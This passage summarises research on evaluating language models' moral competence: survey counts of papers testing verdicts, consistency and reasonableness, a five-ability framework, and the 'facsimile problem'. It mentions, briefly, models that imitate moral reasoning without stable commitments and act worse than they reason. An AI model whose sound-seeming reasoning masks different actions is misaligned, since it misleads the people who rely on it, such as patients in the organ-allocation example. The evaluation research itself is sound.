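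*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluate language models' moral competence. Of these, 52 compared the model's verdicts with a reference answer, 28 tested whether its verdicts were consistent, and only 10 tested whether they were reasonable, meaning within the range of acceptable views. The paper recommends relying more on consistency and reasonableness. Consistency isn't enough alone, since an agent that always favours its owner is consistent. Testing reasonableness still requires judges, but people who disagree about the trolley problem can agree that choosing victims by race is indefensible.

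In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) object that most tests also highlight the morally relevant features of a scenario for the model. They score five abilities instead: identifying those features, weighing them, connecting them with reasons, reaching a coherent judgement, and recognising when information is missing. Only 3 of the 69 papers in the survey tested the last ability. An agent in the berry garden needs the first ability before any other, because nobody will tell it that its neighbour is starving.

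*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) reports that models match or exceed human experts at identifying morally relevant facts and weighing moral considerations. But a model might imitate the form of moral reasoning without having stable commitments. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) calls this the facsimile problem. Snoswell and colleagues add that current models understand morality far better than they act on it. A hospital that wanted agents to help allocate organs would therefore need to check which patients received the organs, however good the agents' reasoning sounded.
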